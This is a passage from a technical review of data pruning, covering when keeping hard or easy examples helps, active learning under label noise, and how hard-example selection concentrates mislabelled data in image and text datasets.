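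This averaging learner would do better with far examples at any sample size. The student of Sorscher and colleagues instead looks for the direction that separates the kept examples with the widest gap, and it benefits more from near examples once it is nearly right. If its direction is 1° off, it disagrees with the teacher on one input in 180, and nearly all of those inputs lie within 0.05 of the boundary. Both directions give the same label to examples farther out, so those examples can't help the student correct the remaining error.

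### Why the share kept has to shrink

Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples speeds up learning only for a while. The error first drops exponentially as the dataset grows, then falls in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, as it does under random selection. A fixed share corresponds to a band of fixed width around the boundary. Keeping 10%, for example, means keeping inputs within 0.126 of it. Once the student's remaining error is much smaller than the band's width, most examples in the band are redundant again.

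The remedy is to prune harder as the initial dataset grows, so that the band narrows along with the error. With the best share at each size, the error falls at least exponentially in the number of examples kept. Sorscher and colleagues also describe this in terms of the information each new example adds about T. Under random selection this gain keeps shrinking, whereas under the best pruning schedule it levels off at 1 nat per example. A binary label can carry at most 0.69 nats (1 bit), so part of that gain has to come from the selection itself. The probe already contains information about the boundary, and its choice of examples reveals some of it. Sorscher and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why the error falls faster than exponentially.

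They tested the predictions on neural networks. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pruned by EL2N, the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the initial dataset grew, as predicted. On CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, the error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger datasets more heavily. For ImageNet they used a compute-intensive memorisation score, which measures how much the probability of the correct label rises when the example is in the training set. They also compared eight existing label-based scores on ImageNet. Most beat random selection, but only a few matched full training with a clearly smaller subset, about 80% of the data. Every score made class imbalance worse, so they had to enforce partial class balance on all the ImageNet subsets. The gains on ImageNet are thus much smaller than the theory might suggest.

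### When the scorer is wrong about the boundary

No real probe matches the teacher exactly. If the probe is off by an angle θ, the examples nearest to its boundary may be some way from the true one. Sorscher and colleagues found that, for each angle, there is a minimum share of examples that it is useful to keep. With abundant data, keeping less than 24% gives no further improvement at θ = 10°, and keeping less than 46% gives none at 20°. Probes at these angles have test errors of only about 5.6% and 11%.

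The limiting shares of 24% and 46% correspond to bands of half-width 0.31 and 0.61 around the probe's boundary. Each band contains roughly nine-tenths of the inputs on the true boundary. A narrower band would start to miss the region where the student needs examples, and the exponential gain would eventually give way to the usual power law. The same pattern appeared in the SVHN experiments. A power law bounded the error from below when the probe that chose the examples had been trained for four epochs, but not when it had been trained for 40.

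Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, object that this theory doesn't count the labels needed to train even an imperfect probe. They study active learning, where the learner starts with unlabelled inputs and has a limited budget for requesting labels. Their learner uses part of this budget to label a random first batch, trains a base classifier on that batch, and uses the classifier to choose which other examples to label. The final classifier trains on all the labelled examples.

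A first batch that is too small gives a poor guide, and one that is too large leaves little budget for well-chosen examples, so the best split lies in between. The same U-shaped curve appeared on chest X-rays for pneumonia diagnosis. When data were scarce, with a pool of one input per dimension, choosing inputs far from the boundary beat choosing near ones if the learner was given the true boundary, as in the earlier theory. When the learner had to use some of its labels to train its own guide, far inputs did consistently worse because they reinforced the guide's mistaken direction.

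The second result matters less to someone pruning a dataset that already has labels, since the probe can train on all of it. Cui and Lu discuss this situation briefly and find two cases where a model does better when trained on the pruned subset than on the full dataset, even though the scorer trained on the data it pruned. They also report a setting where a mixture of near and far examples beat either kind alone.

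### Three directions: labeller, pruner and truth

So far the labels have been correct and only the scorer has made errors. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, allow errors in both. Their inputs are again Gaussian, but three weight vectors replace the teacher and the probe. The labeller's vector produces the training labels, the pruner's vector determines which examples count as hard, and the true vector produces the test labels.

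Three cosines measure how closely the labeller, the pruner and the truth agree: ρ between labeller and truth, ρ* between pruner and truth, and ρ_g between pruner and labeller. With angles in radians, the labeller's test error is arccos(ρ)/π and the pruner's is arccos(ρ*)/π. A labeller with ρ = 0.9 makes an angle of 25.8° with the truth and gets 14.4% of labels wrong.

Those errors are far from uniform. Write t for an input's distance from the true boundary. The labeller's vector is 0.9 times the true direction plus 0.436 times some perpendicular direction, so the score it gives the input is

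0.9t + 0.436s,

where s is the input's component along that perpendicular direction. It is an independent standard Gaussian number. For an input on the positive side, the label is wrong when this score is negative, that is, when s < −2.06t. The probability of that is Φ(−2.06t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

| Distance t from the true boundary | Probability of a wrong label |
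|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.002% |

The wrong labels fill a wedge between the labeller's boundary and the true one. This noise is concentrated near the boundary, which makes selecting examples by distance risky even if the distances are exactly right. About 45% of labels are wrong in the nearest tenth of the inputs, 27% in the nearest half, and 2% in the farthest half.

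The reassuring result of Menon and colleagues does not cover this noise, because every label inside the wedge is wrong. A learner with unlimited data from this labeller would learn the labeller's boundary exactly and mislabel the same 14.4% of examples.

### What the theorem claims

Theorem 2 of Dohmatob and colleagues compares rules that keep the same share p of the data and select examples only by their distance from the pruner's boundary.

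- If the labeller and the pruner are both excellent (ρ → 1 and ρ* → 1), keeping the hard examples gives the lowest test error.
- If the labeller is poor (ρ < 1) but the pruner is excellent (ρ* → 1), keeping the easy examples does.

The learner minimises squared error on the kept examples. With unlimited data its solution is simple to write down. Let u be the pruner's direction and v the perpendicular direction that, together with u, spans the labeller's vector. For each direction, the learned weight is the average product of label and input along that direction, divided by the average squared input along it. Let b_u and b_v stand for the two average products, counting discarded examples as zero, and let γ be the average squared input along u, counted the same way. Along v the corresponding average is just p. The learned vector is then

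(b_u/γ)u + (b_v/p)v,

and it makes an angle of arctan(γb_v / (pb_u)) with the pruner's direction.

When the pruner points in the same direction as the truth, this angle is the learner's error. Examples far from the boundary reduce this error because the labeller and the truth nearly always agree there, which makes b_v small. For the labeller with ρ = 0.9 and a perfect pruner, the formula gives a test error of 4.0% when the learner trains on the farthest half of the examples, 13.2% on the nearest half, and 14.4% on all the data or a random half.

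The nearest half does slightly better than the full dataset, despite having nearly twice the rate of label errors, because of how the pruner selects examples. Inputs in a narrow band vary little along the true direction, and dividing by that small variance gives the direction extra weight. A learner trained on examples chosen by a perfect pruner therefore gets information about the true direction from the selection as well as from the labels.

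### How far the theorem reaches

"Poor" in the second part covers any labeller that makes errors. A labeller with a 1% error rate counts as poor if the pruner makes none. It is therefore more useful to compare the labeller with the pruner. Practitioners often have reason to think the labels are more accurate than the scoring model, or don't know which is more accurate.

The theorem also assumes a linear model with Gaussian inputs, no regularisation, and far more examples than dimensions. This last assumption makes the first part weaker than it sounds. With perfect labels and unlimited data, training on everything gives zero error, so pruning can only do harm, and the theorem ranks rules by how little harm they do. For example, with a perfect labeller and a pruner that is 10° off, keeping the nearest half gives an error of 1.4%, while keeping the farthest half gives 5.6%, because far examples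 pull the learner towards the pruner's mistaken direction. The theorem also doesn't help to choose the share of examples to keep, since p is fixed in advance.

The claim that each rule is the *unique* best one seems too strong. In the last example, replacing a few of the near examples with the farthest 0.3% of the dataset, while still keeping half the data, lowers the error from 1.4% to about 0.1% by the same formula. Keeping only hard examples is still clearly better than keeping only easy ones, but a mixture is better than either, much as Cui and Lu found in their setting.

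For finite data, Dohmatob and colleagues derived the exact test error for any share of examples kept and any rule of this kind. Across 15 simulated settings, their formula differed from the simulated error by 1.8% on average. They then plotted keep-hard selection against random selection for 100 and 5,000 examples, each with a perfect and an imperfect labeller. Keeping everything was best in three of the four cases. In the fourth, with 5,000 examples and a perfect labeller, a small set of hard examples was best.

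This figure omits keep-easy selection, so it can't test the second part of the theorem. Its stated settings also conflict. A footnote sets the cosine between pruner and labeller to 0.5, and gives the pruner the same cosine with the truth as the labeller has. When the labeller is perfect, its cosine with the truth is 1, so the pruner's must be 1 too. The pruner and labeller would then point in the same direction, and the cosine between them would be 1, not 0.5. The broad pattern is believable because it matches the result of Sorscher and colleagues that hard examples need abundant data, but the exact curves are less reliable.

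### Checking the label as well as the distance

A rule that uses only distance cannot distinguish B from D, so Dohmatob and colleagues also study a label-aware rule. It keeps an example only if its label matches the pruner's prediction *and* its distance passes the test. The first condition means that the signed margin under the pruner must be positive. Keeping hard examples under this rule means keeping those with small positive margins, which selects B and rejects C and D.

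The same kind of formula gives the test error for this rule. The table shows the results for the labeller with ρ = 0.9 and a perfect pruner.

| Examples kept | Share of data kept | Wrong labels among them | Test error, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Farthest half | 50% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Nearest half | 50% | 26.7% | 13.2% |
| All with agreeing labels | 85.6% | 0% | 8.2% |
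| Farthest half, agreeing labels only | 49.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Nearest half, agreeing labels only | 36.6% | 0% | 6.0% |

Checking the labels helps in every row, and it more than halves the error for the nearest half. Noticeable error remains even with no wrong labels, because dropping the mislabelled examples empties the wedge between the labeller's boundary and the true one. The remaining examples fit both boundaries and any boundary in between, so the learner can't use them to tell which is right. Doing better would require correcting the labels in the wedge instead of deleting the examples. Any filter that removes systematic errors near the boundary has this limitation, however accurate it is.

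The result also depends heavily on the pruner being perfect. If the pruner makes the same mistakes as the labeller, their labels agree and the check removes nothing.

### The ImageNet experiments

To test whether the switch from easy to hard examples occurs in practice, Dohmatob and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet images with labels predicted by a network (pseudo-labels). The same network chose which examples to keep, and they varied its quality by changing the size of its training set. When it was trained on 160,000 examples, keeping easy examples gave lower error than keeping hard ones. When it was trained on 1.2 million, keeping hard examples gave lower error, and the result was close to that of a model trained on the true labels. They used the same total number of training steps for every dataset size, so that models trained on smaller datasets would not do worse just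 because they trained for less time.

I would read this experiment as support for a crossover, but not for one particular explanation of it, because less data goes along with a worse labeller. Easy examples could work better because data is scarce, as Sorscher and colleagues would expect, or because the labels are poor, as in Theorem 2. The theorem also requires an excellent pruner, whereas here the pruner is exactly as good as the labeller.

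In a second test, they retrained the model repeatedly on its own pseudo-labels. Performance stayed stable when each model trained only on hard examples, but got worse over the rounds when it trained on all of them, a failure known as model collapse. This result does not fit easily with the second part of the theorem, which they connect to model collapse and which favours easy examples when the labeller is poor. The figure's caption describes the selected examples as hard and *valid*, so if the procedure also checked validity, that check may explain some of the stability. They also apply the theory to mathematics data for language models.

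### What random noise near the boundary does

The wedge is a harsh kind of noise because its errors are all in the same direction. Older theory on active learning covers a milder kind, in which labels near the boundary are random but still right more often than wrong. It gives exact rates for how much this noise reduces the advantage of boundary examples.

Without label noise, a learner that chooses examples near the boundary can need far fewer labels than one that uses random examples. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label switches at an unknown threshold. A learner that repeatedly asks for the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval finds the threshold to within 1% after seven queries, while random examples require about a hundred. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved an equivalent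 result for linear classifiers in d dimensions, for a broad class of input distributions that includes the Gaussian. In each round, their algorithm requests labels only in a band around its current boundary, and it narrows the band as the boundary improves. Reaching error ε takes on the order of d × log(1/ε) labels, compared with d/ε for random examples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 460 labels against 10,000.

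The proof uses the same geometry as the example of the student that was 1° off. When two linear classifiers are separated by a small angle, almost all their disagreements fall within a band whose width is proportional to the angle, so labels from outside the band help little in choosing between them.

The effect of noise depends on how it behaves at the boundary. As before, let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. Under the Massart condition, also called bounded noise, |η(x) − 1/2| never falls below some constant c > 0. Uniform noise meets this condition. If 20% of labels flip at random, η jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as the input crosses the boundary, so a learner can average several nearby labels to tell which side an input is on. Querying near the boundary remains exponentially better than random sampling, although the constants get worse as c shrinks.

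The Tsybakov condition lets η approach one half. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, use a version that is easy to picture for a single threshold θ*. Near the threshold they require

|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ c|x − θ*|^(κ−1),

with a matching upper limit of the same form. The exponent κ measures how flat η is. At κ = 1 it jumps, as under bounded noise. At κ = 2 it crosses one half in a straight line, and above that it flattens out, so that labels near the threshold are close to coin flips. They consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because small measurement errors in the inputs would smooth out any jump.

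They show that, with n labels, the error above that of the best possible classifier can't fall faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) for a learner that chooses its queries, or n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) for one that takes random examples. They also give methods that essentially reach these rates. At these rates, reaching an excess error of ε takes (1/ε)^(1/κ) times as many labels with random examples as with chosen queries. The table uses ε = 1% and sets all constants to 1, so it shows the trend, not realistic label counts.

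| κ | Labels when querying near the boundary | Labels with random examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 | 460 | 22 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 460 | 2,200 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 6,300 | 1.6 |

As κ grows without limit, both numbers approach 10,000 and the advantage disappears. More complicated boundaries in higher dimensions raise both numbers, but the ratio stays the same under their formulas. Balcan and Long get a matching result for linear classifiers, where the number of labels grows as (1/ε)^(2a). Their noise parameter a is 0 for bounded noise, where the growth is only logarithmic, and rises towards 1 as the noise near the boundary gets worse.

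Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, proved that under Tsybakov's noise model, active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning once the target error is small enough, provided that the set of candidate classifiers has finite VC dimension, a limit on its complexity. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that in problems without such a limit, under a closely related condition due to Audibert and Tsybakov, no active learner gains anything over passive learning when the inputs are spread nearly evenly. The difference lies partly in whether the condition allows regions where η is exactly one half. Neither label is better in such a region, and a learner can waste any number of queries finding that out.

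Computation is another obstacle, because the sharpest results for noisy data give a sufficient number of labels but don't guarantee an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2023) gives a fast algorithm for linear classifiers whose label count grows as (1/ε)^((8−6α)/(3α−1)), where α runs from 1 for bounded noise down to just above 1/3. An earlier fast algorithm by Zhang and Li, which works only for α above 1/2, has the exponent (2−2α)/(2α−1). At α = 0.6 the exponents are 5.5 and 4, while the best possible exponent, ignoring computing time, is about 0.8. Noise near the boundary can therefore increase the label counts of known fast methods far more than the theory of label counts would suggest.

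An active learner chooses an input before it sees the label, so under uniform noise the examples it picks contain no more errors than the rest of the data. A pruning rule based on the signed margin, however, uses the label, and a wrong label can make the margin small or negative. Active learning theory therefore supports selecting examples by their distance from the boundary much better than it supports keeping the examples with the highest loss.

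The noise also differs. If we consider only distance from the boundary, the wedge resembles the κ = 2 case, because the chance of a correct label rises almost linearly from one half as inputs move away. But in Castro and Nowak's setting, label errors are independent and average out over repeated queries, while the labeller in the wedge would give the same wrong answer every time. An active learner that queried this labeller near the boundary would find the labeller's boundary with very few labels and still get 14.4% of the test set wrong.

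## What goes wrong when some labels are wrong?

When some labels are wrong, the hard examples that a selection rule keeps usually have a larger share of wrong labels than the full training set. This increase is called *error enrichment*. Its size depends on how the rule scores examples and on where the errors lie, but the calculation is always the same.

### How the share of wrong labels rises

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses this identity:

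wrong share among the kept = noise rate × share of wrong labels kept ÷ share kept.

Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 examples (20%) have wrong labels, and a rule keeps half the data. If the 25,000 examples it keeps include all 10,000 wrong labels, 40% of the kept examples are mislabeled. A random half would include about 5,000 wrong labels, so the share would stay at about 20%. The share of wrong labels rises whenever a rule keeps a larger fraction of the wrong labels than of the data as a whole.

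The smaller the share of data kept, the larger the worst-case share of wrong labels in it. Horváth and colleagues show that if a selection rule ranks every wrongly labelled example above every correctly labelled one, the share of wrong labels in the subset equals the noise rate divided by the share of data kept, up to 100%. At a noise rate of 10%, keeping half the data gives 20% wrong labels, keeping a quarter gives 40%, and keeping a tenth gives 100%.

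Real scores don't perfectly separate wrong labels from correct ones, so it helps to know how good a score must be at finding errors before selecting by it starts to collect them. Horváth and colleagues answer this using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as harder than a randomly chosen correct one. This probability is taken over all pairs of one wrong and one correct label, and α is the share of examples kept.

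1. When a rule keeps the correct example of a pair and drops the wrong one, the score must have ranked the correct example as harder.
2. A random subset keeps a share α of the correct labels and drops a share 1 − α of the wrong ones, so α(1 − α) of the pairs look like this.
3. A subset cleaner than random contains more such pairs.
4. The share of pairs in which the correct example ranks as harder is 1 − AUROC. If this is below α(1 − α), the subset cannot be cleaner than random.

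The threshold is therefore an AUROC of 1 − α(1 − α) at any noise rate. It is 0.75 when half the data remains, 0.81 when a quarter remains and 0.91 when a tenth remains.

In one test, Horváth and colleagues gave wrong labels to the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the largest gradients. The loss of a single small network then detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.93, and the mean loss of three networks reached 0.98. Keeping the highest-loss quarter gave a subset with 77% wrong labels using one network and 87% using three. Averaging over more networks raised the AUROC further. EL2N and GraNd need averaging to work well on clean data, but averaging also makes them better at detecting wrong labels, so keeping the highest-scoring examples keeps more of the errors.

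### Uniform and boundary-concentrated noise

Whether a score selects many mislabelled examples depends on whether it uses the label and whether the errors cluster near the boundary. The Gaussian model from the previous section lets us calculate the effect of each combination. We assume that 20% of the labels are wrong and that the scorer's boundary is exactly the true one. For boundary-concentrated noise, we use a labeller whose boundary is 36° off, which also gets 20% of the labels wrong. The signed margin represents all the scores that use the label, since with two classes they rank examples in the same order.

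| Noise | Score | Wrong labels in the hardest half | Wrong labels in the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Boundary distance | 20% | 20% |
| Uniform | Signed margin | 40% | 100% |
| Boundary-concentrated | Boundary distance | 33% | 47% |
| Boundary-concentrated | Signed margin | 40% | 100% |

Under uniform noise, boundary distance does not enrich errors, for the same reason as in active learning: the rule never looks at the label.

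Under the same noise, the hardest half by signed margin contains every wrongly labeled example, plus the correctly labeled examples within 0.49 of the boundary. The worst errors, which are clear images with wrong labels, like C, are selected first. Every kept example farther than 0.49 from the boundary has a wrong label, so a new model trained on this half would see clear images only with wrong labels.

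This advantage disappears when wrong labels are concentrated near the boundary, as it did with the labeller in the previous section. The share of wrong labels in the half of the examples nearest the boundary rises from 20% to 33%, and using the signed margin raises it to 40%.

The last two rows assume a scorer that uses the true boundary. A scorer that learned the labeller's boundary would predict every label as given, so its signed margin would equal its boundary distance. With either score, the half of the examples nearest its boundary would then have 33% wrong labels, because the region where the labels are wrong is equally close to both boundaries.

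The first row is less reliable than it looks, because in practice the scorer trains on the noisy labels. Cho and colleagues tested a score that doesn't use the label directly, the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several classes. With 20% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, a network trained on the highest-entropy half reached 44.9% accuracy, against 58.1% for a random half and 46.9% for EL2N. On Tiny ImageNet at the same noise rate, entropy was less than two points worse than random selection. Cho and colleagues computed entropy at the end of training, when a network has usually begun to fit the wrong labels. The network may then split its probability between the true class and the assigned one, which makes a clear but mislabelled image look ambiguous. The accuracy results alone can't confirm this, since a high-entropy subset may also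 do worse because it is a poor sample of the data.

Some evidence suggests that ignoring the label makes selection worse on clean data. Paul and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of CIFAR-10 under each of three label-free variants of their scores, and none did significantly better than a random half. But this is weak evidence about boundary distance, because the variant closest to it kept the examples whose predicted probabilities were furthest from uniform, and so favoured confident predictions over examples near the boundary.

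### The sliding-window experiment

Paul and colleagues were the first to show the problem for EL2N. They scored the CIFAR-10 images at epoch 10 and sorted them from easiest to hardest. They then moved a window containing 40% of the images in steps from the easy end to the hard end, training a new ResNet-18 at each step. If the hardest examples were the most valuable, the last window should have given the best accuracy.

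Accuracy rose as the window moved, but dropped once the window reached the 500 or so top-scoring images. The best subset leaves these images out even with the original labels. They tended to be blurry, taken from odd angles or set against unusual backgrounds.

In the noisy version, the labels of a random 10% of the images were shuffled among those images. Some images received a label of the same class, so roughly 9% of all labels were actually wrong. The best window moved towards easier images and left out more of the hardest ones. By the identity above, up to 22.5% of the labels in the hardest 40% of this dataset could be wrong. Images with shuffled labels tended to have higher EL2N scores than the others, and an image's own score tended to rise after its label changed.

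Paul and colleagues also tracked how quickly the network's gradients for small groups of images changed from one epoch to the next, a sign of how much those images drive the learning of features. The gradients changed faster for groups with higher EL2N scores, but with shuffled labels, the rate fell sharply for the highest-scoring groups. The researchers suggest that the network may stop learning from these images.

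The effect depends on how much of the dataset is kept. When Paul and colleagues widened the window to half of the clean dataset, leaving out the highest-scoring images no longer raised accuracy, because a subset that large contains enough ordinary images that a few hundred strange ones do no harm. They also warn against always leaving out the highest-scoring images, because an image that is the only one of its kind in the training set can score high too, and memorising it may help on similar test images. They recommend choosing both ends of the window on a validation set.

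### Labels written by people

Shuffled labels are uniform noise, so the sliding window tests only that half of the table. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*, measured enrichment when the wrong labels came from human errors. They trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10N, selected subsets with several rules and counted the wrong labels in each. One rule kept the images with the smallest gap between the two highest predicted probabilities. This gap is similar to boundary distance and does not use the label directly. Another rule kept the images with the highest GraNd scores, which use the label. The results below are for single-worker labels, about 18% of which are wrong.

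| Share kept | Smallest top-two gap | Highest GraNd | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.7% | 67.5% | 90% |
| 40% | 25.7% | 41.7% | 45% |
| 60% | 22.5% | 28.6% | 30% |
| 80% | 19.7% | 21.5% | 22.5% |

GraNd comes close to the limit, retaining about 93% of all the wrong labels when 40% of the data is kept, so pruning removes mostly correct ones. The top-two gap enriches errors less, but with 20% of the data kept, the share of wrong labels is still about 1.6 times the original. This fits the four cases if people mislabel images near the boundary more often. Some of the rise may come from the network having learned the errors, because it had already trained on the noisy labels for ten epochs.

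About 40% of the "worst" labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong. Among the fifth of examples ranked hardest by GraNd, 91.5% had wrong labels, compared with 54.6% for the top-two rule. Selecting so many wrong labels can make even training methods designed for noisy labels fail. Park and colleagues trained on the subsets with DivideMix, which tries to correct suspicious labels during training. On a fifth of the single-worker data, it reached 87.5% accuracy with random selection, 68.5% with the top-two rule and 21.8% with GraNd. DivideMix has to infer the right labels from correctly labelled examples, and GraNd selects few of those.

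### Language data

In *BERT on a Data Diet*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2022) tested GraNd and EL2N on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on two tasks. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AG News, it assigns each news item to one of four topics. They computed the scores after one epoch and averaged them over five runs.

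Keeping only the hardest examples worked less well than it had on CIFAR-10. Subsets of either dataset did worse than the full data, and on MNLI the hardest examples did worse than random ones when less than 60% of the data was kept. Scores from early in the first epoch were even less reliable, because selecting by them gave very unequal numbers of examples from the three MNLI classes.

Removing the highest-scoring examples helped here too. Fayyaz and colleagues kept the hardest 70% of the data, then removed the few percent with the highest scores. On MNLI, BERT did better when trained on the remaining 66% of the data than on all of it. On AG News, training on 67% of the data gave accuracy comparable to the full set, but no higher.

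The highest-scoring examples that Fayyaz and colleagues print look mislabelled. One AG News item, about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a college football practice, is labelled "business". An MNLI pair is labelled neutral, although everyone is chanting in the first sentence and silent in the second. These examples have EL2N scores of about 1.41, almost the maximum, so every run was nearly certain of another class. Fayyaz and colleagues did not relabel the data, so it is unknown how much more common label errors are among high-scoring examples than in the rest of the data.

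If removing the hardest examples improves accuracy, that doesn't prove they were mislabelled. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with 5% to 30% of the labels changed at random. Removing the hardest 5–10% of examples, ranked by TracIn or by how much the input raises the model's probability of the label, gave a small but persistent gain in accuracy. Yet at 30% noise, the hard examples overlapped little with those whose labels had been changed, with similarity indices of about 0.11 and 0.09.

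If that index is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined, and the hard set is a tenth of the data, then 33–40% of the hard examples were mislabelled, compared with 30% of a random sample. The scores barely detected the errors, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Keeping the hardest examples by these scores would raise the share of wrong labels only slightly. A larger increase requires a score that finds wrong labels, and it is less certain that scores can do this on text than on images.

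### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Guo has the most detailed measurements of how enrichment grows as selection gets stricter. The study concerns test benchmarks. People often build difficult benchmarks by keeping only the images that strong classifiers get wrong. A correct prediction is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, so such a benchmark may collect label errors as a pruned training set does.

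The main data are the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which people have relabelled twice. In the relabelling that Guo treats as the main reference, annotators marked every noticeable object, and a label counts as wrong if its class is not among them. By this standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the images, used 66 of them (all trained with ImageNet labels) to fit a curve, and tested the curve on most of the others.

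The last two columns of this table follow from the identity.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Share of wrong labels kept | Share of correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Those one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 23.5% | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| Those at least 50 of the 66 get wrong | 11.5% | 42% | 43% | 7% |
| Those all 66 get wrong | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

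The strictest selection keeps only about a fifth of the wrong labels, but most of the images it keeps are mislabelled because it removes a much larger share of the correct labels. Another 26% of the selected images have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of one object where no model predicts a class that is present, which are the images a benchmark builder would want.

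Each time the share of images kept halves, the share of kept images with wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.34 if more models must fail on an image, or 1.49 if one model must fail on more random crops of it. Going from 23.5% of images kept to 3.8% is about 2.6 halvings, so a factor of 1.34 per halving would raise the share with wrong labels from 28% to about 60%, close to the measured 61%. For two families of models that Guo had not used to fit the curve, its predictions of that share were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

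Guo ranked the images by confidence, using the 66 classifiers' average probability for the assigned label, and kept as many of the lowest-ranked images as the strictest selection contained. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and the two sets shared 77% of their images. So keeping the least confident examples, as many pruning rules do, selects wrong labels at about the same rate as keeping the examples every model gets wrong.

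The curve fails in several settings, and the identity helps to explain why.

- **Restricted classes.** The makers of ImageNet-A, a set of natural images chosen to defeat classifiers, let their model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to the validation images, the curve predicted 60.4% wrong labels, but the true share was 24.1%. Ruling out 800 classes removes many mistakes, and these seem about as common on correct labels as on wrong ones. The selection therefore becomes smaller without becoming more selective for errors.
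- **Zoomed crops.** Another rule keeps an image only if a classifier fails on all 324 zoomed crops of it. The wrong share then rises by a factor of only 1.24 per halving. Among the images that a ResNet-50 misses at the centre, some crop gives the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled ones but also for 78% of the mislabelled ones, perhaps because a crop shows a similar-looking object.
- **CIFAR-10.** Here the curve predicts too few errors, by 10.1 points on average. Only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong, but about half of the 13 to 36 images that survive the strictest selections are mislabelled. Good classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so little else is left.
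- **ImageNet-V2.** On this newer set of test images, 67% of those that all 66 models miss have wrong labels, while the curve predicts 46%. For the images that one ResNet-50 misses, the prediction is accurate.

The CIFAR-10 result suggests that better models make the problem worse. Across the 66 ImageNet classifiers, the share of wrong labels among a model's mistakes rises from 18% for AlexNet, an early network, to 42% for the most accurate classifier. When a stronger model scores examples for pruning, wrong labels should therefore be more concentrated among the examples it ranks hardest.

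These results are for test images, which the classifiers had not trained on, so applying them to training-set pruning is an inference. A pruning score usually comes from a network that has trained on the images and their labels and may have memorised some of the wrong labels. Guo's setting is therefore closest to pruning with scores from early in training or from a model trained on other data. Pruning also usually keeps more than 3.8% of the data. When about a quarter is kept, the relevant figure is 28% wrong labels, compared with 11.1% overall. Park and colleagues' results on training images make the inference more plausible, although their images were much smaller.

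### Loss of coverage is a separate problem

Hard-example selection can also fail when every label is correct, because it selects too few ordinary examples, as the clean-label results at small shares showed. A poor result on noisy data therefore doesn't by itself show that wrong labels caused it. Comparing the same rule with and without noise helps to separate the two causes. Cho and colleagues also ran EL2N and random selection on CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise. The table compares those test accuracies, in percent, with the earlier ones for the original labels. The last column gives the largest share of wrong labels that the noisy subset could contain.

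| Share kept | EL2N, original labels | Random, original labels | EL2N, 20% noise | Random, 20% noise | Largest possible wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.1 | 75.2 | 59.9 | 61.8 | 29% |
| 50% | 69.0 | 71.7 | 46.9 | 58.1 | 40% |
| 30% | 34.6 | 64.9 | 19.3 | 50.1 | 67% |
| 10% | 8.9 | 45.1 | 6.8 | 32.0 | 100% |

When 70% of the data is kept, EL2N beats random selection by about two points with the original labels and trails it by about two with added label noise. When half is kept, EL2N trails by under three points with the original labels and by eleven with added noise, so the wrong labels cause most of the deficit. When 30% is kept, EL2N trails by 30 points even with the original labels, and added noise hardly changes the gap. Loss of coverage is enough by itself to make a subset of that size perform far worse than a random one.

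A rough check using the 50% row suggests that a higher share of wrong labels can account for EL2N's extra loss. With 20% noise, at most 40% of the labels in the half that EL2N keeps can be wrong. In a separate run with 40% noise, Cho and colleagues trained on a random half, which had about 40% wrong labels, and got 43.2%, a little worse than EL2N's 46.9%.

The two failures can also make each other worse. When Horváth and colleagues kept the quarter of CIFAR-10 that EL2N scored as hardest, accuracy was 83.6% with clean labels, about four points below a random quarter. With 10% uniform noise it was 27.5%, against 81.8% for the random quarter. At most 40% of the kept labels can be wrong, which seems too few to explain a fall of 56 points on their own. The Gaussian model suggests a reason. With 10% noise and a quarter kept, a perfect scorer keeps only wrongly labelled examples beyond 0.21 from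 the boundary. The correctly labelled majority therefore consists of ambiguous pictures, and the subset has no clear, correctly labelled ones to outweigh the clear pictures with wrong labels.

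## How does confidence filtering work, and what does it discard?

Confidence filtering drops the hardest examples, so it works only if the model gives wrong labels a low probability. Large networks fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones.

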